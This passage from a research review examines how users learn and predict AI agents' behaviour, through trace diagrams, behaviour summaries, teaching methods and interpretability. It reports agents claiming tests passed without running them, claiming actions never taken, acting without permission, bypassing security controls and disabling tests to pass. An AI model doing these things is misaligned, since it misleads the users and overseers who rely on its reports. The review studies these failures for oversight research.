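Two other experiments had better results. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. Each action is a node, lines show how actions follow from one another, and failed actions are red. Twenty people read excerpts from real sessions and answered ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They used the diagram for half of the questions and a plain text log for the rest. With the diagram, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

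Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested a similar diagram, Trace2Flow, on people who use agents at least weekly. The comparison was a chat window with a progress checklist and the result. With the diagram, participants recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

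Every run in that experiment contained an error, such as accepting a job candidate from a fictional place as a resident of Europe, so someone who judged every run a failure would have scored 100%. The diagram may have made people better at telling failed runs from successful ones, or only more suspicious. Their better recall of the steps suggests that they learned something from it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence, such as the prompt, the steps and the output.

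These results are compatible with the disappointing ones for Magentic-UI because the participants had different tasks. The answers to the VibeTrace questions were in the excerpt, and software can easily mark a failed command in red. When an agent guesses a child's ticket price, no step registers as a failure, so the user has to question where the price came from to catch the guess. The comparisons also differed, since Magentic-UI's ordinary trace already had screenshots and summaries that a plain log lacks.

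All three experiments tested whether people understood a finished run, and none asked them to predict the next one.

### Comparing the plan and the report with the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls. They sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how far each log departed from the plan:

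$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{planned steps that match the log in the same order}}{\text{all planned steps}}$$

Suppose the flight agent plans to find the cancellation notice, compare fares, claim the refund and buy a ticket, but buys the ticket before it claims the refund. At most three of the four planned steps match in order, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, the average divergence was 0.36, and agents never carried out 28% of their planned steps.

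Departing from the plan wasn't a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code when it had strayed further. An agent that finds cheaper flights from another airport halfway through a search should change its plan. However, a user who learns an agent's habits from its plans will expect many steps that it never takes.

The median session had 59 actions, but the median closing report made only four claims. On average, a report referred to 9% of the actions, largely because the study matched each claim to at most one action. Under that rule, four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one claim is "I searched six booking sites". The figure therefore reflects the length of reports more than their honesty. A language model that tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the report alone scored only 0.20 out of 1, but nobody gave people the same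 test.

The results for individual claims are more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, and found no action that supported 63 of them. These were difficult cases, so the rate for ordinary claims is probably lower. An automated check of all the claims found 35% unsupported, but it agreed so poorly with the human check that they draw no conclusion from it. In one unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests had passed although it hadn't run any. In another, an agent reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The traveller's agent would be making the same kind of claim if it wrote "your refund is on its way" after only opening the form.

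The study also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the log. It scored each report by the share of its steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. The median score was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan. But the score rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and the researchers conclude that a report drifts back toward the plan when the agent has abandoned it.

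Part of that correlation follows from how the score is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score can't be above zero. It can be positive only if the agent skipped or reordered planned steps. The conclusion may still be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

A user can't treat a report that omits many actions as a warning either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

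### Choices that leave no mark

Even a complete log may not show a reader where the agent made a choice. For *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked alone for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One found out by accident that an agent had set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that an agent had followed its plan, then discovered that it had carried out one step incorrectly. A third described "forks in the road" where the agent had taken one of five possible paths without mentioning the others.

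A log may well record the number 20, but only as one setting among hundreds, without marking it as a decision. The researchers responded by building Atlas, which displays a run as a tree. Its branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and the recorded reasons. Such a tree could show the traveller the rejected flights that are missing from her confirmation emails.

Fourteen researchers reviewed one long run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window. Their median rating of how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 for Atlas and 3.8 for the chat window, although the chat window also contained the rejected options. Eight of them got ideas for what to investigate next from the branches the agent hadn't followed.

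These are ratings, however, and the experiment didn't check whether the participants' understanding was correct. The green ticks also raised confidence without helping people find errors. Atlas's reasons come from the agent's own record of the run, so they may be incomplete or wrong in the same ways as any self-explanation. The researchers in the interviews said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions were relevant, so a tree that only seemed to explain those decisions might also lead them to delegate more.

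### Failures that users expect to miss

To find out what goes wrong when people delegate, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed a list of 23 types of failure, and a language model found 6,623 examples in 4,367 of the posts. The types fall into seven groups:

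| Group | Share of examples | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | It does something consequential without asking |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
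| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | It passes a test by switching the test off |

The shares reflect what Reddit users, many of them programmers, chose to write about. People can't post about failures they didn't notice, so failures that are easy to miss are probably more common than the table shows.

The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios, each about one type of failure. Each participant saw five of the 23 types and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the types, the two ratings had a correlation of −0.61, so people tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. Examples include bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting an action that never happened.

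Participants rated descriptions of failures, so the study doesn't show that they would miss these failures in practice. They may also have judged a failure more serious because it sounded hard to catch. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may help people notice a failure, but people can only report having experienced a failure if they noticed it.

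Users also forget much of what they have seen. Before reading any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. The scenarios then helped them remember more, and at least one person had experienced each type. For instance, 13 of 16 people had used an agent that flattered them too much, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A user who lists her agent's weak points from memory will therefore probably leave out some she has already encountered.

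### Which record would reveal a non-refundable fare

Suppose the airline sells the traveller's direct flight for $140 without a refund and for $165 with one. Its website selects the $140 fare in advance, the agent leaves it as it is and pays, and nothing it writes mentions refunds. A week later her meeting moves, and she learns that she can't get her money back. Each record would have given her a different chance of finding out in time:

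| Record | What it probably contains | Would it reveal the fare type? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Book a cheap direct flight" | No, because the agent wrote it before seeing the fares |
| Live steps | "Choosing a flight", with the fare page visible for a few seconds | Only if she is watching and reads the page |
| Permission request | The flight, the total and the card | Only if it includes the fare conditions |
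| Full trace | The text of the fare page, then a click on "Continue" | Yes, if she knows what to look for |
| Closing report | "I booked your direct flight for $140" | No, although the sentence is true |

The trace is the best of these, but none of its steps is called something like "choose the non-refundable fare". If the conditions were behind a link that the agent never opened, the word "refund" might not appear, and she would have to notice that a step was missing. A diagram like VibeTrace's would show nothing in red. Comparing the report with the log wouldn't help either, because the agent did what it reported.

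The list of assumptions in the specification that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested suits this case better. She could read the line "assumed that you don't need a refundable ticket" in two seconds. In those studies, however, people wrote the lists by hand, and an agent that didn't recognise the fare as a choice might not list it. Her most dependable source may be the airline's confirmation email, which the agent didn't write.

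After a user finds a mistake in a booking agent's trace, she still has to work out what the agent will do on her next trip. It may always buy the cheapest fare, or it may accept whatever the website has preselected, and she can't tell which from a single trace.

### Detail and attention

Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took nearly four minutes to judge each answer, whichever display they used. If the traveller could rebook a flight herself in ten minutes, checking the agent that carefully would take more than a third of the time it saves her. If she reads only the report, she avoids spending that time but never learns about the fare.

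In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% sometimes skimmed or skipped an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of what their agents had done. These results are compatible if people want logs to consult after a problem rather than to read every day, but logs used only that way won't help them spot the problem beforehand.

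*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. Some said that developers need to see the inner workings in detail to find bugs, while users are better served by summaries and a clear statement of what the system can and can't do. One pointed out that products very rarely come with a list of things they can't do. The sentence "this agent does not compare refund conditions" would help the traveller more than fifty pages of trace, because she could read it once and apply it to every later booking.

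Agents can also save users' attention by interrupting them less often and for better reasons. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. A request to buy a non-refundable ticket would then carry a stronger warning than a request to open a web page.

Designers can't always know in advance which choices matter to a user, though. Aquarium tickets had a different price each day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the agent to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. If the agent asked about every such choice, users would again face a stream of requests that they approve without reading. Paying $25 more for a refundable fare may be a waste for someone travelling to a wedding with a fixed date but worthwhile for someone whose meetings often move, and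 the agent may lack the information to tell which of them it is booking for.

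## Ways to make an agent's behaviour easier to learn

The traveller has learned about her agent from whatever trips came up. The company that built it could teach her more deliberately, by choosing which examples she sees, describing the agent's habits, or having the agent teach her in conversation. The company could also change the agent to do what she already expects. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on game-playing programs, simulated robots and image labelling, rather than on agents built on language models.

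### Showing the decisions that matter most

Most of what an agent does is routine, and people stop paying attention long before they have seen everything. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes an algorithm that makes videos of an agent's key moments, much as scouting agencies do for athletes.

The algorithm needs an agent that assigns a value to each action it could take. This value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have such estimates. A situation is important if the choice of action makes a large difference:

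$$\text{importance}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Amir and Amir applied it to agents playing a version of Pac-Man:

1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games and calculate the importance of each situation it meets.
2. Save the first five situations as clips of 40 moves each, so that viewers see what led up to the decision and what followed.
3. When a more important situation comes up, replace the least important clip.
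4. After saving a clip, wait 50 moves before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

Suppose the flight agent had such values, measured in points, and met three decisions:

| Decision | Value of each option | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Which booking site to open first | 80, 79 or 78 | 2 |
| Fare type | Non-refundable 85, refundable 80 | 5 |
| Connection | Two hours 80, forty minutes −100 | 180 |

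If the summary had room for only one clip, the algorithm would show the traveller the connection, and she would learn that her agent avoids tight ones. It would leave out the fare type, because this agent assigns little value to refunds. The scores come from the agent's own estimates, so a summary can miss a decision that matters to the user if those estimates understate its importance. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

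In a test of the summaries, 40 people watched clips of two Pac-Man agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents if they picked the better one. The three agents used in the test had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips. (If 60% of people chose correctly from random clips, for instance, 78% would with HIGHLIGHTS.) The odds were 12 times as high as when people saw only the start of the agent's play. The opening moves were most misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took early risks that looked like mistakes.

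The most important moments in a game can all look alike, so a summary might show five narrow escapes from a ghost. A second version of the method therefore compares each new situation with the most similar clip already in the summary, and replaces that clip if the new situation is more important. In a test with 48 people, this version made it easier to tell the two weaker agents apart. Participants often mentioned a clip in which the weakest agent got eaten.

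People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they had judged the agents. In one comparison, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

Choosing the better agent is also easier than predicting what it will do. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that early studies of such summaries mainly tested whether people could judge an agent's skill and whether to trust it. Amir and Amir listed prediction as something to measure later. HIGHLIGHTS has since become a standard baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries with it, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used it to evaluate a tool that lets users search for the behaviour they want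 to see.

None of these agents was a language model with tools, and the method would need changes to work on one. A language model agent normally has no list of action values. A developer could estimate them by finishing the task many times from each option, but that would take a lot of computation. The formula also counts the worst possible action, however absurd. An agent with access to an email account could delete the whole inbox at any moment, so nearly every step would count as important. Amir and Amir expected this kind of problem with any agent that has many possible actions, and they doubted that video clips would suit a personal assistant.

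### Examples chosen for what they rule out

HIGHLIGHTS does not account for what the viewer already believes. If the traveller worked out from the first clip that her agent avoids tight connections, she learns nothing from a tenth clip of it doing so. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a method that chooses each example by how much it differs from what the viewer would expect after seeing the earlier ones.

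In a simplified version of their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud. Viewers know that both matter, but not how much. The robot first takes two extra steps to go round some mud, so viewers can conclude that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps. They may now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. In the next demonstration, going round would take four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through. Viewers now know that crossing mud is at least as bad as two steps but no worse than four, which another two-step detour would not have shown them.

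The method automates this reasoning. It keeps track of every set of costs that fits the demonstrations so far and samples some of them as beliefs the viewer might hold. For each possible demonstration, it works out the route a person with each belief would expect. It then shows the demonstration that rules out the most remaining beliefs, and repeats. An older method by the same researchers compared the robot's route only with routes that differed by a single initial move, and few people would have expected those routes.

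In an online study of 216 people, participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three simple worlds, then predicted the robot's best route in new ones. They got 44% of the hard tests right with the new method, compared with 37% with the old one, but accuracy on easy tests fell from 90% to 83%. The overall difference was not significant, and participants found the new demonstrations more mentally demanding.

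Lee and colleagues also tried introducing the features gradually, for example by teaching the cost of mud before the value of a charging station. This had no significant effect on its own, but the results for the four groups suggest why the easy tests went badly:

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 91% | 39% |
| Old method, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% |
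| New method | 75% | 42% |
| New method, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% |

The whole loss on easy tests came from people who saw surprising examples about several features at once. They may have been trying to explain too much. However, in two of the worlds this group also saw somewhat less informative demonstrations, so that every group would watch the same number. On hard tests, the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant.

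A similar approach could work for the flight agent. If the traveller has seen it pay $30 to avoid a 5 a.m. departure, the most useful second example is a trip on which it refused to pay $90, which would place its limit between those amounts. A third example at $60 would narrow that range further, while ten examples of it booking cheap midday flights wouldn't narrow it at all.

This assumes that the agent always weighs the same features in the same way and that the user knows which features those are. Lee and colleagues told participants which features mattered, so they only had to work out the weights. The feed experiment by Popowski and colleagues showed that users often fail to think of the right feature in the first place. A language-model agent also has no written list of weights, so a developer would have to run it on many test trips to find revealing pairs of bookings.

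The researchers also estimated how hard each test would be from the share of a viewer's likely beliefs that would lead to the right prediction. People correctly answered 86% of the tests rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard. A company that can reasonably estimate its customers' beliefs could use the same calculation to find the decisions they are likely to mispredict, and have the agent ask about those.

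### Describing behaviour in words

Telling people the rule an agent follows may make its behaviour easier to learn. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, did this for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. A small decision tree determined all of the car's actions from the answers to up to three yes-or-no questions. The researchers gave 231 people this rule as a chart, plain text, simplified text or computer code. Both before and after reading it, participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next.

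People who had the chart correctly predicted about one more of the four clips than people who had either kind of text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the chart, so a company that chose between the two by asking customers which they liked would have picked the less effective format.

Nobody can fully describe a language model's behaviour, but a developer can describe parts of it, and the most useful part may be where the model fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers with notes about the kinds of case the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

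The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could control its mistakes. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was correct on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, 2 of the 5 in one difficult group and 1 of the 5 in another. The notes appeared beside the difficult items.

On the reviews, people who had the AI and the notes were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and on the birds they were about 8 points more accurate. They were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without the notes. On the satellite images, neither kind of help made a difference, since people working alone already got about 90% right.

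The notes helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people without any AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Adding the notes removed that harm. However, the notes didn't improve accuracy on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it.

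Participants could have worked out that they should reverse the AI's answer whenever a note appeared. Each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing those answers and accepting the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The AI alone got 22, and participants averaged fewer. A note telling them to choose the opposite answer might have helped more than a percentage. Similarly, "check the date on any flight that leaves just after midnight" is more useful to the traveller than "94% of dates are correct".

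Participants in that experiment didn't have to remember the notes or decide when they applied. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can do both. It followed up an attempt by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues to teach people where the language model GPT-3.5-turbo fails at multiple-choice questions. That lesson hadn't made people more accurate at answering questions with the model's help.

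Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, since a person may know that the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. They gave 20 people the same lesson and asked them, before and after it, whether they would rely on the model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at anticipating the model's failures.

The lesson also caused new mistakes. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions where the descriptions didn't really fit. A traveller who reads that her agent "gets confused around midnight" might likewise distrust its handling of every overnight flight. The study was small, had no control group and used the same questions before and after the lesson.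 Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

A developer also has to choose which failures to describe. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures: *coverage*, the share of all errors that fit a description, and the *error ratio*, the number of wrong cases that fit it divided by the number of right ones. Suppose the flight agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 bookings. "Foreign trips" covers 40 of the mistakes, or 80%, but also fits 360 correct bookings, so its error ratio is only 0.11. "Departures just after midnight" covers 30 mistakes, or 60%, and fits 30 correct bookings, so its error ratio is 1. The developer should warn the traveller about midnight departures, because a warning about every foreign trip would be wrong nine times out of ten.

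As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to warn users about. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five types of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its mistakes. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its mistakes. If an agent's remaining mistakes are scattered across many situations, a short list of warnings will miss most of them. The study tested models that answer questions, whereas an agent can go wrong at many more points in a long task.

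### Letting the model teach

A fixed list of warnings is the same for every user, whereas a good teacher finds out what the pupil has misunderstood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should do this for people who want to understand them. The approach has three components:

- *Proactive assistance*: the model offers explanations and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question.
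- *Multi-turn interaction*: understanding builds up over a conversation, with room for follow-up questions and corrections.
- *Mutual mental model*: the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user form a better mental model of it.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero that could also talk. The idea builds on *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. After studying examples, four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that showed these concepts. The imagined tutor might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, introduce one unfamiliar concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", and set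 puzzles just beyond what she could solve alone.

A flight agent could teach the same way. It might notice that the traveller keeps overriding its choice of layover, show her two itineraries and ask which one it would book. If she guessed wrong, it could explain the difference and show her a harder pair.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this conversational approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could teach its user something false, and conversation may miss important behaviour that nobody thinks to ask about. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that examine the model directly.

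An honest model may still describe its own behaviour inaccurately. Kim and colleagues write that models have little understanding of why they do well at some things and badly at others, and they hope that user and model can find out together by working through hypothetical cases. In later tests by Blandfort and Pawar, however, models' general forecasts of their own behaviour were almost unrelated to what they did. It would therefore be safer for the software to run the agent on each practice itinerary and show the traveller what it books than to have the agent say what it would book.

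The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's questions shape the explanation. In an ordinary experiment, everyone in a group gets the same explanation, but here two people may have completely different conversations, and the same person may not get the same one twice. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same objection, and adds that a model's fluent account of itself may be unfaithful or invented. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether people can afterwards predict the model's behaviour on new examples. During development, they would use other language models in place of users to make testing faster and cheaper.

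A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows a danger in that shortcut. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of a behaviour such as flattery or very short answers. They then asked the model to define the word, and tested the definition by putting it into a prompt and measuring whether it produced the same behaviour.

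Some definitions passed this test but made no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that had learned a word for single-sentence answers and gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" made the model's replies much shorter. A language model standing in for a student might therefore rate this an excellent explanation, even though a person would learn nothing from it.

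No published study seems to have tested the full proposal with people yet. Similar terms can cause confusion. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), for example, presents statistical models designed to be easy for AI agents to interpret, but leaves open whether people would also find them easier to interpret.

### Making the agent do what people expect

A developer who knows what users wrongly expect could change the agent to match those expectations. Sometimes this has no downside. If an agent can search three booking sites in any order, it may as well use the order its user would. Some unexpected behaviour is a fault, and fixing it is better than explaining it. But Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said that correcting one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways.

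Making an agent act as people expect is a problem when the unexpected action is better. In the building experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues, the route people expected had almost three times the cost of the robot's best route. The risks taken by the best Pac-Man agent put off viewers who saw only the opening moves, although it went on to score about 70% more than the weakest agent. Training it to look sensible to those viewers might have removed some of what made it good. AlphaZero would also have missed its new chess concepts if it had learned to play only the moves that grandmasters expected.

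One way to make an agent more predictable is to subtract a penalty whenever it considers an action its user wouldn't expect:

$$\text{score} = \text{value of the action} - \lambda \times \text{surprise}$$

Here λ sets how much predictability is worth. Suppose the flight agent can save the traveller $60 by flying her into a neighbouring airport, and surprise is 1 for that airport and 0 for her usual one. If λ is $40, the saving outweighs the penalty for surprise, so the agent books the cheaper flight. If λ is $80, it books the flight to her usual airport, which is more predictable but costs her $60 more.

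Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent lacks a relevant fact. Suppose the neighbouring airport saves her $60 on nine trips out of ten, but on the tenth a colleague is waiting at the usual airport and the change costs her $700. The surprising choice then loses her an average of $16 a trip (0.1 × 700 − 0.9 × 60), so the predictable agent is better. If the problem arises on only one trip in twenty, the surprising choice saves her an average of $22 a trip.

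Asking first can work better than both. If the agent proposes the other airport and she turns it down when it doesn't suit her, she saves an average of $54 a trip in the first case, minus the value of the time she spends answering. Asking first works for an occasional large surprise, but not for every small one.

People's expectations can also be a poor target. In the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o gave strangers far more than people predicted. Training it to match the average prediction would make it less generous, and many individual predictions would still be wrong, because people's predictions varied with their own generosity.

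Developers of language models already apply a broader version of the same idea by training them to follow published guidelines, but the models don't always do so. A narrow rule enforced by ordinary software, such as a spending limit, is more reliable, and the agent can still search in ways the traveller would never have thought of. However, a spending limit won't help her when the agent makes a surprising choice that costs less than the limit.

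## Watching behaviour compared with inspecting weights, activations and attention

The company that runs the flight agent may also be able to look inside the model. An engineer with access to the weights can record every activation as the agent makes a booking, which no customer can do. She and the traveller have different kinds of information, and having one kind doesn't automatically provide the other, so she doesn't necessarily understand the agent better.

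A model's internals describe the computation that produces an act, such as all the numbers in the network at the moment the agent chose a fare. A behavioural model describes which acts follow from which situations, for example "It pays up to $40 to avoid a dawn departure."

### Having one without the other

The traveller can know the $40 rule without knowing how the model arrives at it, since quite different computations could produce the same rule. For instance, one program might sort thirty fares by repeatedly swapping neighbouring fares that are in the wrong order, while another repeatedly picks out the lowest fare left. Both produce the same list, so she couldn't tell from the result which program she was using, and she wouldn't need to.

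An engineer who has all of an AI agent's weights may still not know what it will book for a traveller. She could find out by running the model on the traveller's request, but then she is also watching behaviour, only faster and more often than a customer can. The weights also don't include the developer's instructions, the stored notes or the airline's website, all of which affect the booking.

Even a small model is hard to predict by following its steps. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people types of model that researchers usually consider easy to interpret. Participants had to work out a model's output for an input, then its output after a small change to that input. They were less accurate when the model needed more operations.

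The amount of computation mattered far less in the feed experiment by Popowski and colleagues. Participants learned from the algorithm's behaviour, and they did well if they already had a concept that led them to the same answers as the algorithm.

### The dispute over attention

Attention patterns are the proportions in which a model draws on different words. A display that highlights the largest proportions seems to show what the model based its decision on, and many researchers once presented it that way.

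Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption on language models of the time. One model scored film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gave a complaint about a dull film 0.01, and its attention fell heavily on the word "waste", which seems a plausible reason for the score. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for a very different distribution of attention across the words. They found one that emphasised "was" instead and still produced a score of 0.01. If the first distribution explained the score, the second did too, even though it emphasised a different word. Shuffling the attention values at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

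They also compared attention with two more direct measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a slight change in the word's numerical representation, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On a scale where 1 means two rankings of the words agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, the agreement between attention and the first measure was about 0.37 on a large set of film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts. The two direct measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

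A simpler model, which processed each word separately and then averaged the results, scored about 0.65 on both sets of texts. The main models processed each text in both directions before applying attention, so the numbers they computed for "was" could already contain information from the words around it. A large share of attention on "was" therefore needn't mean the word itself mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention and left everything else alone, although a model learns its attention together with its other parts. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

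- Give every word an equal share, and see whether the model does any worse. If it doesn't, its attention can't explain much.
- Train the model several times from different random starting points, to learn how much attention varies anyway.
- Take the attention proportions from a trained model, freeze them, and see how useful they are in a simple diagnostic model.
- Train a whole new model to give the same answers with different attention, instead of altering one prediction at a time.

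"Attention is not not Explanation" found models with misleading attention that gave nearly the same answers as the originals. But a diagnostic model did badly when given the attention weights from these models, which suggests that the original weights contained real information about the words. The paper concluded that the earlier "Attention is not Explanation" had not shown that attention is useless for explanation.

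Both papers can be right, because attention may carry some information about which words matter without identifying the only words that could have produced the answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants a faithful ranking of words should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. It also noted that the reader of such explanations was often implicitly a developer. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

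Neither side had asked whether an ordinary user would learn anything from seeing attention. Akula and Zhu (2022) came closer in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. Using only tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance, they tested whether seeing it increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. But trust and reliance are doubtful goals, since a display that made people trust an unreliable model would do harm. They also don't show whether people could predict the model better.

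The traveller would gain little even from a perfect ranking of words. It might show that "cheaply" and "reasonable" had the most influence on her booking, but not that the agent stops at $40. It also couldn't include missing words, such as a mention of her sick child, that might have changed which flight the agent booked.

### What people do with a model they can see into

The models in that dispute were too complicated to follow by hand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used one that fits on a screen. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the fixed numbers, while others saw only the formula's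 predictions.

All participants saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, those in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict for twelve more, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they were no more inclined than the others to follow the model, and they lost accuracy as a result, because it generally estimated prices better than they did.

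The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the model's formula corrected these prices less than people who didn't, even though the formula gave anyone who could read it the information needed to spot the mistake. For example, if a formula added $300,000 for each bathroom, a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms would be priced $600,000 higher for the two extra bathrooms, which few buyers would value so highly.

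Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted participants from the apartment, and two of the later experiments support this. When people had to estimate the price before they saw the model, those with the visible formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out the odd layouts, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People seem to have understood the formula well enough but overlooked the bathrooms. In an unplanned analysis, participants who saw all eight numbers did worst, even at predicting the model's estimates.

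Here, seeing the internals did help people predict the model, but only when there were two numbers to look at, and it made them worse at noticing when the model was wrong. If the flight agent displayed how it weighs price, time and comfort, the traveller might likewise study the weights and not notice that the flight lands on the wrong day.

An agent that acts over time gives viewers still more to take in. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 people to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent had learned a value for each action, as in the Pac-Man study by Amir and Amir, but with the value split into kinds of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies:

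$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *c* stands for a kind of reward, and the parts add up to the value of action *a* in situation *s*. If the flight agent had values like this, it might give the following points:

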